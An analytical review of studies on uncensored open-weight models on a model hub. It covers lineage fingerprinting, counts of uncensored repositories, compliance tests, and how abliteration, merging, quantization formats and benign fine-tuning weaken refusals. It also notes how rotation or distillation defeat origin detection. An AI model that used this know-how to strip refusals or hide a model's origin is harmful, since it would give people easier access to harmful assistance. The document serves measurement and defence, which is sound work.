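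Spanner found 82 of 83 documented parent–child pairs at a threshold that wrongly links 1% of unrelated pairs from different laboratories. It found 78 when Ritch added unrelated pairs from the same laboratory to the comparison. The pair it missed in the easier test was Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-1B. Meta made the smaller model by cutting down the larger one and then training it by distillation. *AWM* (2025) reports no errors on its own set of 150 pairs, some with up to 5.5 trillion tokens of further training, and Spanner came close on the same pairs. But AWM can't compare models with different vocabularies. It is also more expensive: Ritch estimates that comparing 1,000 models of 8 billion parameters would cost about $3,700 with AWM and $30 with Spanner, excluding downloads.

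The distance D is a poor indicator of how a model was modified. The median fine-tune was 0.141 from its parent, while an 8-bit copy was 0.020 from its original, a 4-bit copy 0.258 and a 3-bit copy 0.528. A 4-bit copy can therefore be farther from its original than a fine-tune is from its parent. Models with long further training had a median distance of 1.441, close to the 1.568 for unrelated models. Distilled students were also 1.568 from their teachers, as expected, since they inherit no weights from them.

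### Which model came first

D(A, B) equals D(B, A), so Spanner cannot show which of two relatives is the parent, or whether both are children of a third model. Upload dates often help, but if someone deletes a parent's repository and uploads the model again, the parent can appear newer than its child. Ritch lists two weight-based methods that estimate direction, MoTHer and Witness Overlap, but both require models of the same shape.

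Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, test whether one particular model is the direct parent of another. They start with the weights of the supposed parent, θ_P, those of the child, θ_C, and those from which the parent's own training began, θ₀. From these they build an artificial model,

θ_Δ = θ₀ + θ_P − θ_C,

which contains the fine-tuning change in reverse. All three models answer the same 300 questions five times each, and a program converts the answers into vectors. If the claim is true, the vectors of the child and the artificial model should together reproduce the parent's. A small neural network, trained on known families, combines them, and the cosine between the result and the parent's vector is the score.

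Typical scores in families of image classifiers were 0.83–0.88 for parents, 0.54–0.57 for grandparents, 0.39–0.45 for great-grandparents and below 0.20 for unrelated models. For language models, the method identified 97% of true relationships in a Llama family and 99% in a Qwen family, with false-positive rates of 2% and 1%. The score depends on which model is treated as the parent, so it can provide evidence of direction where D can't. However, the results mainly show that the method can distinguish a parent from a grandparent or an unrelated model. The two language-model families were also small, and the method requires θ₀, models of the same shape and enough computing power to run them.

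| | Bin Adil and Aamir (modelDNA) | Ritch (Spanner) | Shang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinship | yes, at equal depth | yes, across shapes and vocabularies | yes, at equal shape |
| Direction | no | no | partly; separates parents from grandparents |
| Merges | proportions, if the candidates are known | close to each parent, no proportions | designed for fine-tunes |
| Quantized files | finds the family, may mistake the type of change | finds the family, distance grows with compression | designed for fine-tunes |
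| Disguise | rotation defeats three of the four signals | ignores rotation, but untested against an adversary | withstands light pruning, weaker under heavy pruning |

Someone determined to hide a model's origin could defeat any of these methods. Distillation removes the evidence from the weights. Shang and colleagues tried to detect distilled image classifiers from their behaviour, and recognised 76% of good copies but only 36% of poor ones. This may matter less for uncensored models than in disputes about theft, because an uploader who advertises a model as uncensored has little reason to disguise its parent.

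### The Pangu dispute

In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of deriving its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) alleged that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen, or expanded it into a larger model and continued training it. The paper's evidence was the first of modelDNA's four signals, the curve of standard deviations across the layers. The two models' curves for four types of attention matrix had correlations of 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927.

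Huawei denied this the next day, saying it had trained Pangu from scratch on its own chips. The group also pointed to a Qwen copyright notice in Pangu's code, according to TMTPost's *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model After Allegations of Copying Alibaba's*. Huawei replied that it had used open-source code and labelled it properly. The notice is weak evidence about the weights, because a developer can train a new model with another company's code. The group's analysis then disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports that an archived copy survived.

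The correlation of 0.927 was unusual, since most pairs among the twelve models in the study scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The method is also generally good, with 99.6% accuracy on a benchmark used by Zhang and Goldstein. But scores within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, a spread that Yoon and colleagues consider natural even among models with shared training infrastructure and methods. Interpreting 0.927 would require knowing how often separately trained models with similar designs and training score that high, and twelve models provide only 66 pairs in total. The curves also reduce billions of weights to one number per layer for each type of matrix, so similar curves don't show that the individual weights match. An embedding alignment test like Zhang and Goldstein's would have addressed descent more directly.

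Even a perfect match would not show which model was derived from the other. Release dates make it implausible that Qwen came from Pangu, but the two could in principle share an unpublished ancestor.

### One true parent and ten false ones

Checking one suspected parent is much easier than searching a hub for an unknown one. Suppose a model has one true parent among 10,000 candidates and is unrelated to the rest. A test that wrongly matches 0.1% of unrelated pairs will return about 10 false parents (9,999 × 0.001). Even if the test always finds the true parent, only about 1 in 11 matches will be correct.

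To average at most one false parent per ten such searches, a test would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 independent pairs of unrelated models without an error, and modelDNA's test had 107. Shortening the list of candidates is easier. If shape, vocabulary and upload date rule out all but 100, a test with the same 0.1% false-positive rate returns 0.1 false parents on average. Ranking the matches also helps, since the true parent will usually be among the closest. The matches will also include siblings and grandparents, which a lower false-positive rate won't remove because they are real relatives.

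Suppose the test is used to check 1,000 declared parent links, of which 980 are correct, and it recognises 99% of true parents. It will flag nearly all of the 20 false links, but also about 10 true ones. A declared link that the test confirms is almost certainly right. About one in three flagged links is a false alarm, so someone should check the flagged links by hand.

### When to check the weights

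Declared parents are good enough for estimating the size of large families. Ritch audited 101 parent labels on the hub and found only two that pointed to an apparently unrelated model. Some other labels pointed to a relative of the model's likely parent, which doesn't change the family's total.

A false parent link can change a count of uncensored models. The eight fine-tunes whose weights differed by only 0.09% from those of the Qwen base model listed the Qwen chat model as their parent. Base models normally have no refusal training, so an analyst who trusted the label could mistake these fine-tunes for chat models whose refusals had been removed.

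Checking the weights is worth the time when a lot depends on one link: a model has many descendants, a popular model suspected of being uncensored lists no parent, or the result could lead to a public accusation or a removal. At two minutes each, fingerprinting all 441,895 text-generation models on the hub would take one machine about 20 months.

A targeted search needs much less computation. modelDNA's reference list contains only foundation models, so a match shows which family a model belongs to but not whether it descends from an uncensored branch. Adding the 3,471 uncensored originals that 10a Labs counted would take about five days, if the program could read them all. Each original would closely resemble its censored parent, so plain cosine similarity would often match a descendant to both. Subtracting the shared base's weights, as in the merge calculation, should separate them, because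 a descendant of the uncensored model would normally retain much of the weight change that removed refusals.

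## Deciding which models count as uncensored

Even a fully correct lineage graph doesn't show which models will answer harmful requests. Hugging Face has a content flag, "Not-For-All-Audiences", but only 16.52% of the uncensored models that Lin and colleagues identified carried it. Researchers have therefore labelled models themselves, and three studies each used a different method.

| Study | Data up to | How it sorted the search results | Repositories kept | What it counts |
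|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 1 July 2025 | neural network on a graph | 11,598 of 17,104 | models without proper safeguards |
| Sokhansanj | 9 September 2025 | rules that drop models of other types | 8,608 | text models that match a keyword |
| 10a Labs | early March 2026 | a language model, GPT-5 | 12,360 of 17,727 | intentional removal of safeguards |

All three started with keyword searches of the hub and differ mainly in what they did with the results. An uncensored model whose name, tags and card contain none of the search terms will usually be missing from all three lists.

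### Keywords

Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* searched model names, tags and cards for 18 terms. Some, such as "uncensored" and "decensor", are explicit, but others, such as "roleplay", "unlock" and "unsafe", are much looser. A role-play model may still refuse harmful requests, a card may use "unlock" to describe productivity gains, and a safety filter's card may explain how it marks text as "unsafe". The term "freed" also matches any account with "freedom" in its name, including one of the busiest publishers in the dataset. Later filters removed image generators, speech recognisers and other models that don't write text, but they kept ambiguous cases and didn't check whether anyone had removed a model's refusals.

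Lin and colleagues tested keyword matching, using their own search terms, on 2,436 labelled models, half of them uncensored. The method labelled 74.18% of the models correctly, with a reported precision of 82.60% and recall of 74.18%. Precision is normally the share of flagged models that are uncensored, and recall the share of uncensored models that are flagged. However, the recall equals the accuracy, which suggests that the reported precision and recall are averages over the censored and uncensored classes.

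If so, the numbers fit either a search that flags nearly every uncensored model and about half of the censored ones, or one that misses half of the uncensored models and flags almost no censored ones. The first is more likely, because the researchers had chosen most of the uncensored models by their "Uncensored" tag, which a keyword search can hardly miss. Careful developers also write about unsafe content in their models' cards, which can cause false alarms.

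### Spreading labels over a graph

Lin and colleagues automated the inference from a model's parents and training data to its safeguards. Their method has six steps.

1. **Nodes.** The graph holds 17,104 models and 1,309 datasets that their records mention. About 92% of the models turned up in searches for 15 terms such as "uncensored" and "NSFW". The others came from searches for popular model names, a public directory of uncensored models, and a list of models used in applications.
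2. **Edges.** Besides the usual links between models, the graph has edges from datasets to the models trained on them.
3. **Features.** A language model converts each node's description and declared parents into a list of 4,096 numbers. A further entry records whether the node is a model or a dataset.
4. **Seed labels.** The researchers labelled 1,218 models as uncensored and 1,218 as censored. They also labelled 171 datasets as censored, toxic or "de-aligned", meaning that somebody had deleted the refusals from them.
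5. **Averaging.** A graph attention network updates each node with a weighted average of its neighbours' features. It learns from the seeds which neighbours deserve more weight.
6. **Classification.** A small neural network turns the result into a probability for each label, and the node gets the most probable one.

For a node v with neighbours u, the fifth step is

h′ᵥ = Σ αᵥᵤ W hᵤ, with αᵥᵤ = exp(eᵥᵤ) ÷ Σₖ exp(eᵥₖ) and eᵥᵤ = aᵀ LeakyReLU(W[hᵥ ‖ hᵤ]).

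Here hᵤ is the feature list of u, and ‖ joins two lists end to end. LeakyReLU shrinks negative numbers. Training sets the values of W and a. The score eᵥᵤ measures how relevant u is to v, and the exponentials convert the scores into weights that add up to 1.

Suppose each model's record is reduced to one number between 0 (clearly censored) and 1 (clearly uncensored). Alder-Blend, the merge of Alder-Clinic and Alder-Uncensored, has a vague card and gets 0.5, while Clinic gets 0.1 and Uncensored gets 0.9. Networks of this type usually count a node among its own neighbours, so the average includes Blend's own number. If the relevance scores are 0 for Blend, 0 for Clinic and 2 for Uncensored, the weights are about 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79, and the weighted average is 0.77, compared with a plain average of 0.5. The network would probably label Blend as uncensored, although nobody has tested whether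 it refuses anything.

### What the 98.85% measures

Lin and colleagues tested the network by five-fold cross-validation. They split the labelled models into five parts, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. Precision was 98.85% and recall 98.86%, or about 28 errors in 2,436 models. There are several reasons to expect worse results on the rest of the hub.

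The labels come from the same descriptions that the network takes as input. A seed counted as uncensored if its uploader had tagged it as uncensored or the directory listed it. It counted as censored if it came from an official organisation and its card mentioned safety training. The test therefore measures how well the network recovers what people wrote about their models. If a card is wrong, the network can repeat the error and still be scored as correct.

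The seeds are also easy cases. Two annotators had to agree on every censored model, which mostly excluded models with vague cards, the ones the method is supposed to help with. And since the censored seeds came from companies and other organisations, the network may have partly learned to distinguish a corporate card from a hobbyist's. Copies could inflate the score further, because compressed versions make up about three quarters of the final list and their cards often repeat the original's text. If one copy is in the training set and another in the test set, the network can classify the second by recognising text it has already seen.

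It's also unclear how much the graph contributes. Label propagation, a simpler method that passes labels along the links without using any text, reached 86.95% accuracy. Five kinds of network that used both links and text reached between 93% and 99%, so the text evidently contributes a lot. The study doesn't include the most useful comparison, a classifier trained on the same text features without the links. The nearest equivalent is Llama-3.3-70B, a chat model that classified each record without training on the seeds and reached 85.43%.

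The network mistakenly labelled Meta's Llama-3.2-1B as uncensored because the model's card warns about unpredictable outputs, although Meta had trained it for safety. Such an error can matter more than one wrong label in 11,598, because the network may pass it on to the model's many derivatives.

### A language model as the judge of records

10a Labs searched for 55 terms, some in Chinese and Japanese, and also collected everything that 15 prolific producers had published. GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 candidates into originals, compressed copies, merges, malicious datasets and false positives. A language model is more flexible than keyword matching because it can distinguish a model card that advertises missing safeguards from one that warns about them.

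GPT-5 rejected 30.3% of the candidates, which gives an estimate of how many search results did not qualify. GPT-5's own error rate is unknown, because 10a Labs ran it once, compared none of its labels with human judgements, and did not measure precision or recall. It kept 12,360 repositories, of which 178 are datasets and 12,182 are models.

Labelling 300 randomly chosen repositories from the kept group by hand would have measured GPT-5's precision to within about 2.5 percentage points, assuming the labellers agreed with it on 95% of them. A second random sample, from the rejected group, would have allowed an estimate of how many uncensored models GPT-5 had wrongly rejected. Neither sample would have included models that the keyword search missed.

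Applying the same rejection rate to Sokhansanj's 8,608 repositories gives a rough estimate of 2,600 false positives. The two studies used different search terms, so the true number could be much higher or lower.

### Asking the models

Labels based on records need a check against behaviour. Two of the studies ran one, by measuring compliance rates in a sample of models.

| | Lin and colleagues | Sokhansanj |
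|---|---|---|
| Models | 84 uncensored, 22 censored | 20 modified, 5 unmodified |
| Prompts | 55 from a public test set | 50 written for the study |
| An answer counts as compliance if | it contains none of 227 refusal phrases | GPT-5 rates it as partial or full compliance |
| Compliance, uncensored or modified | 69.29% | 80.0% |
| Compliance, censored or unmodified | 23.12% | 19.2% |

Both found a very large difference, so models that people label uncensored do, as a group, answer far more harmful requests. The exact percentages are much less reliable, and we can learn little about the models from the gap between 69.29% and 80.0%. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a large audit of open-weight models, notes that such results depend heavily on the benchmark, the evaluator and the mix of prompts.

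Lin and colleagues drew five prompts from each of 11 categories of harm. Uncensored models answered 89.05% of the requests about malware but only 39.76% of those for adult content, which is surprising because many of the listed models were made for erotic role-play. The scoring may explain the low figure, since a response that contains any refusal phrase counts as a refusal, even if the model gives a short warning and then answers in full.

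The harm scores support this explanation. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B also rated the responses from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full assistance), and GPT-4o's average score for uncensored models was 4.24. If this average covers all responses, as the description suggests, the 31% with a refusal phrase must have averaged at least 2.5, even if every other response scored 5. That is too high for plain refusals. For adult content, the same calculation gives 3.0. The true compliance rate is therefore probably higher than 69.29%.

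The sample isn't quite a random draw from the list either. The researchers picked 12 models for each of four ways of making an uncensored model, then added the parents of those 48. The other 36 of the 84 uncensored models tested must therefore be parents. Compressed models make up about three quarters of the list but only a quarter of the 48, so 69.29% is not an estimate for the whole list. The paper reports that all 84 were uncensored, but it doesn't state what compliance rate a model needed to pass.

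Sokhansanj avoided public test sets because people who remove refusals from models may have trained on them. DeepSeek R1 drafted the prompts, and Sokhansanj edited them by hand. Many of the prompts concern EU or Chinese regulations. Some of the Chinese ones, such as a request for a poem praising Taiwan's sovereignty, would be unremarkable in most other countries. A model that writes the poem is counted as complying with an unsafe request, which raises the compliance rate for ordinary models too.

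The choice of judge made a big difference. On 300 answers that Sokhansanj had classified by hand, GPT-5 agreed with him on whether the model had complied 99.7% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 97.3% and Llama-3.3-70B only 68.3%. Llama-3.3-70B is also one of the two harm raters used by Lin and colleagues, though with different instructions. GPT-5's agreement is high, but it was measured against only one person's classifications. An earlier version of *Uncensored AI in the Wild* used a DeepSeek model as judge and reported compliance rates of 74.1% for modified models and 18.8% for unmodified ones. Some of the six-point difference between versions may come from the prompts, whose description also changed. The older figure is still in circulation, and 10a Labs quote it.

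The 20 modified models came from a ranking that favoured large and recent ones. The smallest have about 14 billion parameters, while the most common size in the dataset is about 8 billion. Eighteen of the 20 have "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names; "abliterated" is a common label for models edited to stop refusing. The test therefore confirms that models with explicit labels mostly comply, but it barely covers the repositories that matched only "roleplay" or "unlock".

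The unmodified models' average of 19.2% is imprecise because it comes from only five models. One of them, which DeepSeek distilled from its larger R1, complied with 39% of the requests, and without it the average falls to about 14%. The five also don't include the parents of all 20 modified models, so the 61-point difference doesn't measure how much each modification changed its parent.

### How often the label is wrong

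A better test of labels is to take models that their uploaders call uncensored and count how many refuse. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) reports such a count for 71 models, of which 57 were uncensored and 14, or about one in five, still refused. If the 71 were a random sample, the true share that refuse would probably be between 12% and 30%. The uncertainty is larger because they were instead as many models from a registry of 273 as one workstation could handle.

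Qwen3Guard, a model trained to recognise unsafe responses and refusals, produced the labels. A second guard model from a different company gave the same label to 55 of 59 models. In three of the four disagreements, the tested model had complied, but the second guard had not classified its output as harmful. Not refusing is slightly different from being harmful, so a study should specify which one its label describes.

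Hurtado mainly studies another labelling method, which examines a model's internals instead of its record. The method compares a model with its parent on two measures. The first is how differently the model's internal activity responds to harmful and harmless prompts, a difference that tends to shrink when somebody removes refusals. The second is how closely the change in the weights follows a single simple pattern. The sum of the two scores separated the 57 uncensored models from 37 harmless derivatives with an AUROC of 0.95, meaning that a randomly chosen uncensored model scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 95% of the time. On model families left out of the calibration, the method flagged 90% of the uncensored models and 11% of the others.

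That error rate is too high for scanning a whole hub. If 10 of 1,000 models were uncensored, the method would find 9 of them but also flag about 109 harmless ones. It is more useful on a short list of suspects, and Hurtado intends a flag as a reason for human review. None of the 37 harmless models were quantizations, so we don't know how often the method would wrongly flag ordinary compressed copies.

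The method needs the right parent for comparison, so checking lineage is useful here too, though a small mistake in choosing the parent may not matter. When Hurtado compared an uncensored chat model with the base model instead of its parent chat model, the weight measure fell from 1.0 to 0.77, still high enough for detection.

### Models that never refused

Even a perfect test of behaviour would not settle whether to count base models that never had refusal training. Lin and colleagues include them, while 10a Labs count only models whose safeguards someone intentionally removed. Sokhansanj also aims to count only those models, but relies on keywords to identify them.

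This affects downloads far more than it affects the number of models. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads for their 11,598 models, which implies about 179 million in all. The ten most downloaded models account for about 85 million, or 47%. Five of the ten are base models, Mistral-7B-v0.1 and four older models from the GPT-Neo and GPT-J series, with 50 million downloads between them. Two more, with 22.6 million, are chat models that Mistral itself published. These seven account for about 40% of all downloads on the list, and none is a copy from which someone had removed refusals.

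Sokhansanj's 8,608 repositories have 43.1 million downloads. Counts were missing for 837 of them, which would add fewer than 5 million if they were as popular as the others. The gap between 43 and 179 million comes largely from which models the two studies chose to include.

A count of uncensored models should include base models if it is meant to measure how easily people can get a model that answers harmful requests. Base models should be left out when measuring how quickly people strip safeguards from new releases, because otherwise the count will rise whenever a company publishes one.

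With a lineage graph, an analyst can record both facts by noting each model's compliance rate and that of its nearest ancestor known to have had refusal training. If Alder complies with 15% of harmful requests and Alder-Uncensored with 80%, somebody has removed refusals. The 4-bit copy should also be compared with Alder, because its direct parent was already uncensored. A role-play model made from a base model may comply with 80% too, but it has no ancestor known to have had refusal training, so it belongs in a separate category. A false parent link, like those of the eight Qwen fine-tunes, would invalidate the comparison.

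### Three totals that don't form a trend

In order of collection date, the three totals are 11,598, 8,608 and 12,360. They don't form a time series. If they did, the number of uncensored models would have fallen by 26% in ten weeks and then risen by 44% in six months. Downloads would have dropped from 179 million to 43 million in those ten weeks. Since all-time downloads only accumulate, that could happen only if the repositories with most of the downloads had vanished. The most popular of these are base models, which were never candidates for a list of modified models.

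The studies also cover different periods. 10a Labs include only repositories published since January 2024, while Lin and colleagues start with the hub's earliest records. The first 36 models they count as uncensored carry the hub's default date of 2 March 2022 and include GPT-J and GPT-Neo, which had no refusals to remove.

To measure growth, an analyst has to apply the same definition and method to every date. The simplest way is to sort a single collection by publication date, as 10a Labs does, although deletions distort the result. Repeated snapshots work better, provided the search terms and the classifier stay the same. When either changes, the analyst should run the old and new versions on the same snapshot to measure the jump that the change causes.

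## What each kind of modification does to safeguards and ability

A derivative's behaviour depends on how its maker modified the parent, so each type of edge in the lineage graph needs its own measurement. The simplest measure is the change in compliance rate from parent to child, Δ = c(child) − c(parent). If Δ were consistent within each edge type, an analyst could test a few models and estimate the rest from the graph.

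### Compliance before and after a change

The compliance test by Lin and colleagues gives the most direct comparison because it covered 12 uncensored models for each of four methods, as well as their parent models. The last column of the table gives the harm scores that GPT-4o assigned, on the scale from 1 to 5.

| Method | Parents' compliance | Derivatives' compliance | Change in points | Harm score, parents and derivatives |
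|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on uncensored data | 20.61% | 77.58% | +57.0 | 1.71 and 4.43 |
| Direct removal of refusals | 12.51% | 68.03% | +55.5 | 1.52 and 4.32 |
| Merging | 62.46% | 65.82% | +3.4 | 3.83 and 4.03 |
| Compression | 71.90% | 68.11% | −3.8 | 4.47 and 4.39 |

Training and direct removal turned models that mostly refused into models that mostly complied. Compression changed little, so a compressed copy of an uncensored model is normally uncensored too. Merges were close to the average of their parents. In one example, the parents complied with 85.45% and 47.27% of the requests and the merge with 58.18%, somewhat below the midpoint of 66.36%.

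Twelve models per method are enough to establish only the large differences. Lin and colleagues give individual rates for four uncensored models. These rates range from 47% to 93%, with a standard deviation of about 22 points. If the rates for models of one type have a standard deviation of 20 points, an average over 12 of those models has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points. The gap of almost 10 points between training and direct removal could easily be due to chance.

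Comparing each model with its own parent removes some of this variation. But even if the change varied by only 10 points from pair to pair, 12 pairs would leave a margin of error of about ±6 points. That is more than the measured effect of either merging or compression, so the true effect of each could be zero.

The sample also contains only models already classified as uncensored, so it leaves out many failed attempts, like the one in five that Hurtado found still refusing. Most of the merged models' parents were probably uncensored already, since they complied with 62% of requests on average. The table therefore doesn't show what happens when someone merges an uncensored model with one that refuses.

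### Merges that don't average

In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) merged a more lopsided pair, both versions of Gemma-3-1B, a small chat model from Google. They trained one to refuse harmful requests, and it refused 88.0% of a set of jailbreak prompts. They trained the other to grade how harmful medical requests are, and it refused 0.8%. If refusal rates averaged the way weights do, an equal merge would refuse 44.4%. Four common merging methods produced models that refused between 81.1% and 85.3%.

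The likely reason is the size of the weight changes. If the two training runs change the starting weights W₀ by d₁ and d₂, an equal merge has the weights

W = W₀ + ½d₁ + ½d₂.

The refusal training used 29 times as much data as the other training, and its changes were four to five times as large in every layer. The two changes were also nearly at right angles. If the refusal training's change (d₂) is 4.5 times as long as the other (d₁), the merged change has a cosine of 0.98 with d₂ and 0.22 with d₁. The merged model therefore differs from the starting model almost entirely in the direction of the refusal training.

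Choudhary and colleagues repeated the experiment with equal amounts of data. The refusing parent now refused 77.0% of the prompts, which puts the midpoint between the two parents at 38.9%. The merges refused 29.2%, 58.8%, 58.8% and 69.2%, so the choice of merging method alone changed the refusal rate by as much as 40 percentage points.

The experiment used one small model, and the parent that rarely refused wasn't really uncensored, since it had learned to reply with a grade instead of an answer. But it still shows that averaging the parents' refusal rates isn't a reliable rule.

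A merge can also weaken refusals when neither parent is an uncensored model. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes merging each of two chat models with its base model. As the base model's share grew, scores on a test of toxic output fell to about the base model's level. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed, staying between 60% and 62% for the Qwen model.

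The paper argues that such merges add no new risk because the base models are already public. This is a good argument about the knowledge a merged model contains, but the merge might also keep some of the chat model's skill at following instructions, which would make that knowledge easier to use.

### Compression depends on the format

Compression usually preserves behaviour, but there are exceptions in both directions. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their compressed copies on 400 jailbreak prompts. At 4 bits, Llama-3.2-3B's compliance fell from 45.0% to 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it wasn't simply better at recognising harm. Compliance in the other two models changed by −2.3 and +3.8 points, neither statistically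 significant. An 8-bit copy of the Llama model behaved much like the original.

To find the cause, Kaya added random errors to the weights, as large as the rounding errors. These changed compliance by several points in either direction, but the shifts averaged close to zero. Halving the real rounding errors still lowered the Llama model's compliance by 5.8 points. The effect therefore comes from the pattern of the rounding errors, not just their size. A copy in Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit GGUF format, showed no such shift.

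*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) found much larger losses in some formats. The audit covered 51 combinations of six models and various formats. GGUF copies at 4 bits or more changed the refusal rate by less than 3 percentage points. But 7 of 11 copies in AWQ and GPTQ, two other 4-bit formats, refused 12 to 68 points less often than their originals. The quality of their text was stable or improved, so a user who checked only quality would probably not notice the fall in refusals.

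An analyst can usually assume that a GGUF copy at 4 bits or more behaves like its parent, but should treat AWQ and GPTQ copies as untested. AWQ and GPTQ make up only about 7% of the quantized models that Lin and colleagues identified.

These large losses also happened to models with intact refusal training. An uncensored original has few refusals, so its copies have fewer to lose. An AWQ copy of an ordinary chat model like Alder is the greater problem, because it may answer harmful requests even though nobody meant to remove its refusals, and a keyword search would probably miss it.

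### Losing safeguards by accident

Fine-tuning can have the same unintended effect, and much more often. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used only harmless data to make 138 fine-tunes of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In 84 of them (61%), compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 points.

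The type of data mattered most. The breakdown of results implies that 81 of the 90 models trained on general instructions and answers crossed the 10-point threshold, compared with 3 of the 48 trained on school maths or medical exam questions. Those three were all versions of OLMo-2-13B trained on maths. The overall 61% therefore reflects the mix of data in the experiment and isn't an estimate for fine-tunes on the hub.

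Some of the losses were as large as those from deliberate removal, so a high compliance rate does not prove that anyone meant to uncensor a model. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests before fine-tuning. After Cao and colleagues fine-tuned it on general instructions, it complied with 34% to 59% when they trained only a small adapter, and with 54% to 84% when they trained all the weights. One version of Ministral-8B reached 91.7%, up from 24.3%.

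Chance also affects compliance. A number called the seed determines the random choices in fine-tuning, such as the order of the examples. When Cao and colleagues changed only the seed, compliance among three otherwise identical runs differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) repeated each training run with five seeds. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model answered between 73% and 82% of 440 unsafe requests. Part of this variation came from randomness in how the models wrote their answers, which made scores differ even between tests of the same model. A single test of a single fine-tune can therefore be misleading.

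Fraser and colleagues also trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions. This raised harmfulness much less than training on answers written by people, which suggests that unfamiliar content or style does more damage than the training process itself.

Published fine-tunes showed smaller and less consistent safety losses. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) started from a census of about 2,700 derivatives of four small models and tested a selection of the derivatives of two of them. On a safety scale from 0 to 100, eight derivatives in the Llama-3.2-1B family scored an average of 4.9 points lower than the chat model. One of the eight is the base model from which Meta made the chat model, and without it the average loss is 3.1 points. Individual results ranged from a loss of 14.2 points to a gain of 6.2.

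Four Qwen derivatives were on average 0.7 points safer than their parent, but they refused far more harmless requests. General ability declined more than safety did, falling by more than 9 points in both families.

There are several reasons not to read too much into these averages:

- Han and Takahashi chose models with good documentation, which may come from more careful developers.
- The original Llama chat model scored only 55.8 for safety, so its derivatives had fewer safeguards to lose. Even a version whose uploader had deliberately removed its refusals scored just 1.9 points lower.
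- Three AI judges rated the answers and agreed unanimously on only 22.4% of them.

Models that lost their safeguards by accident don't count as uncensored, but there could be many. If a tenth of the 191,072 fine-tuning links in the hub census by Laufer and colleagues led to such models, there would be about 19,000 of them, more than any published list of uncensored models contains. The true share is unknown, and many of those links don't involve chat models. A study of how easily people can obtain harmful answers should test a random sample of ordinary fine-tunes as well as models with suspicious names.

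### Whether refusals come back

A descendant of an uncensored model can refuse again if someone retrains it or merges it with a model that strongly refuses. Nobody seems to have counted how often this happens on the hub, but researchers have run experiments on repairing models after fine-tuning.

Results from Cao and colleagues suggest that accidental damage may be repairable. They fitted simple classifiers to the internal activity of the original chat models, and the same classifiers could still separate harmful from harmless requests in all 138 fine-tunes. The distinction was still present inside the fine-tuned models, even though they refused harmful requests less often. A repair might therefore only need to restore refusal, not reteach the model which requests are harmful.

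Han and Takahashi developed a small adapter that strengthens refusals. They compute it once from the original chat model and can then add it to any fine-tune of that model without further training. They compared it with two earlier methods, RESTA and SafetyLock. RESTA also changes the weights, while SafetyLock adjusts the model's internal activity as it runs. The table shows the average change, in points, for the eight Llama derivatives.

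| Repair method | Safety | Acceptance of harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and Takahashi's adapter | +8.5 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| RESTA | +5.9 | +1.6 | −0.5 |
| SafetyLock | +5.8 | −13.8 | −6.2 |

The adapter brought the average safety score above that of the original chat model. It worked less well on larger models. Safety improved by only 1.3 points in an 8-billion-parameter Llama family and by 5.6 points in a 27-billion-parameter Qwen family, where acceptance of harmless requests fell by 7.6 points. Uncensored derivatives in these larger families tended to change less than safety-oriented ones. The judges' disagreements also affect these figures, and relying on a single judge could turn some safety gains into losses.

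*SafeMERGE* (2025) describes another approach, which merges only selected layers of a fine-tune with those of a safe model. In a version of Llama-3.1 trained on maths, this reduced harmful output below the original chat model's level. The repaired model got 78.50% of the maths problems right, slightly more than before the repair.

These repair methods are useful for a company that wants to use somebody else's fine-tune. They do little to stop the spread of uncensored models, because a repair creates a new model and leaves the old repository and downloaded copies unchanged. People who want an uncensored model also have no reason to repair it.

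### What uncensored models lose in ability

Removing refusals has little effect on a model's score on a standard knowledge test. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) gives scores for six models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. After refusals were removed, three models gained 0.4 to 0.7 points, two changed by 0.1 or 0.2 points, and Qwen3-32B fell from 74.7% to 72.6%. The average change was −0.1 points. With 1,000 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so even the largest drop may be partly chance.

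The researchers modified these models themselves, and a careless uploader might do more damage. Han and Takahashi tested a sample of published models, which gives a little evidence on this. The Llama derivative whose refusals had been deliberately removed lost 1.9 points of general ability, less than any of the other seven. But the original chat model scored only 16.9 out of 100 on the same test, so the test was too hard to measure small losses well.

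Uncensoring a model can change its behavior even when its test scores stay the same. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) reports an experiment with a betting task that the original models never refused. Uncensored versions of a Gemma and a Qwen model bet on a rise 12.2 and 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals, respectively. Both also used fewer words that express uncertainty. The Gemma version became less confident and the Qwen version more confident, so some side effects vary between models. An uncensored model used as an agent may therefore make different decisions from the original even on harmless tasks.

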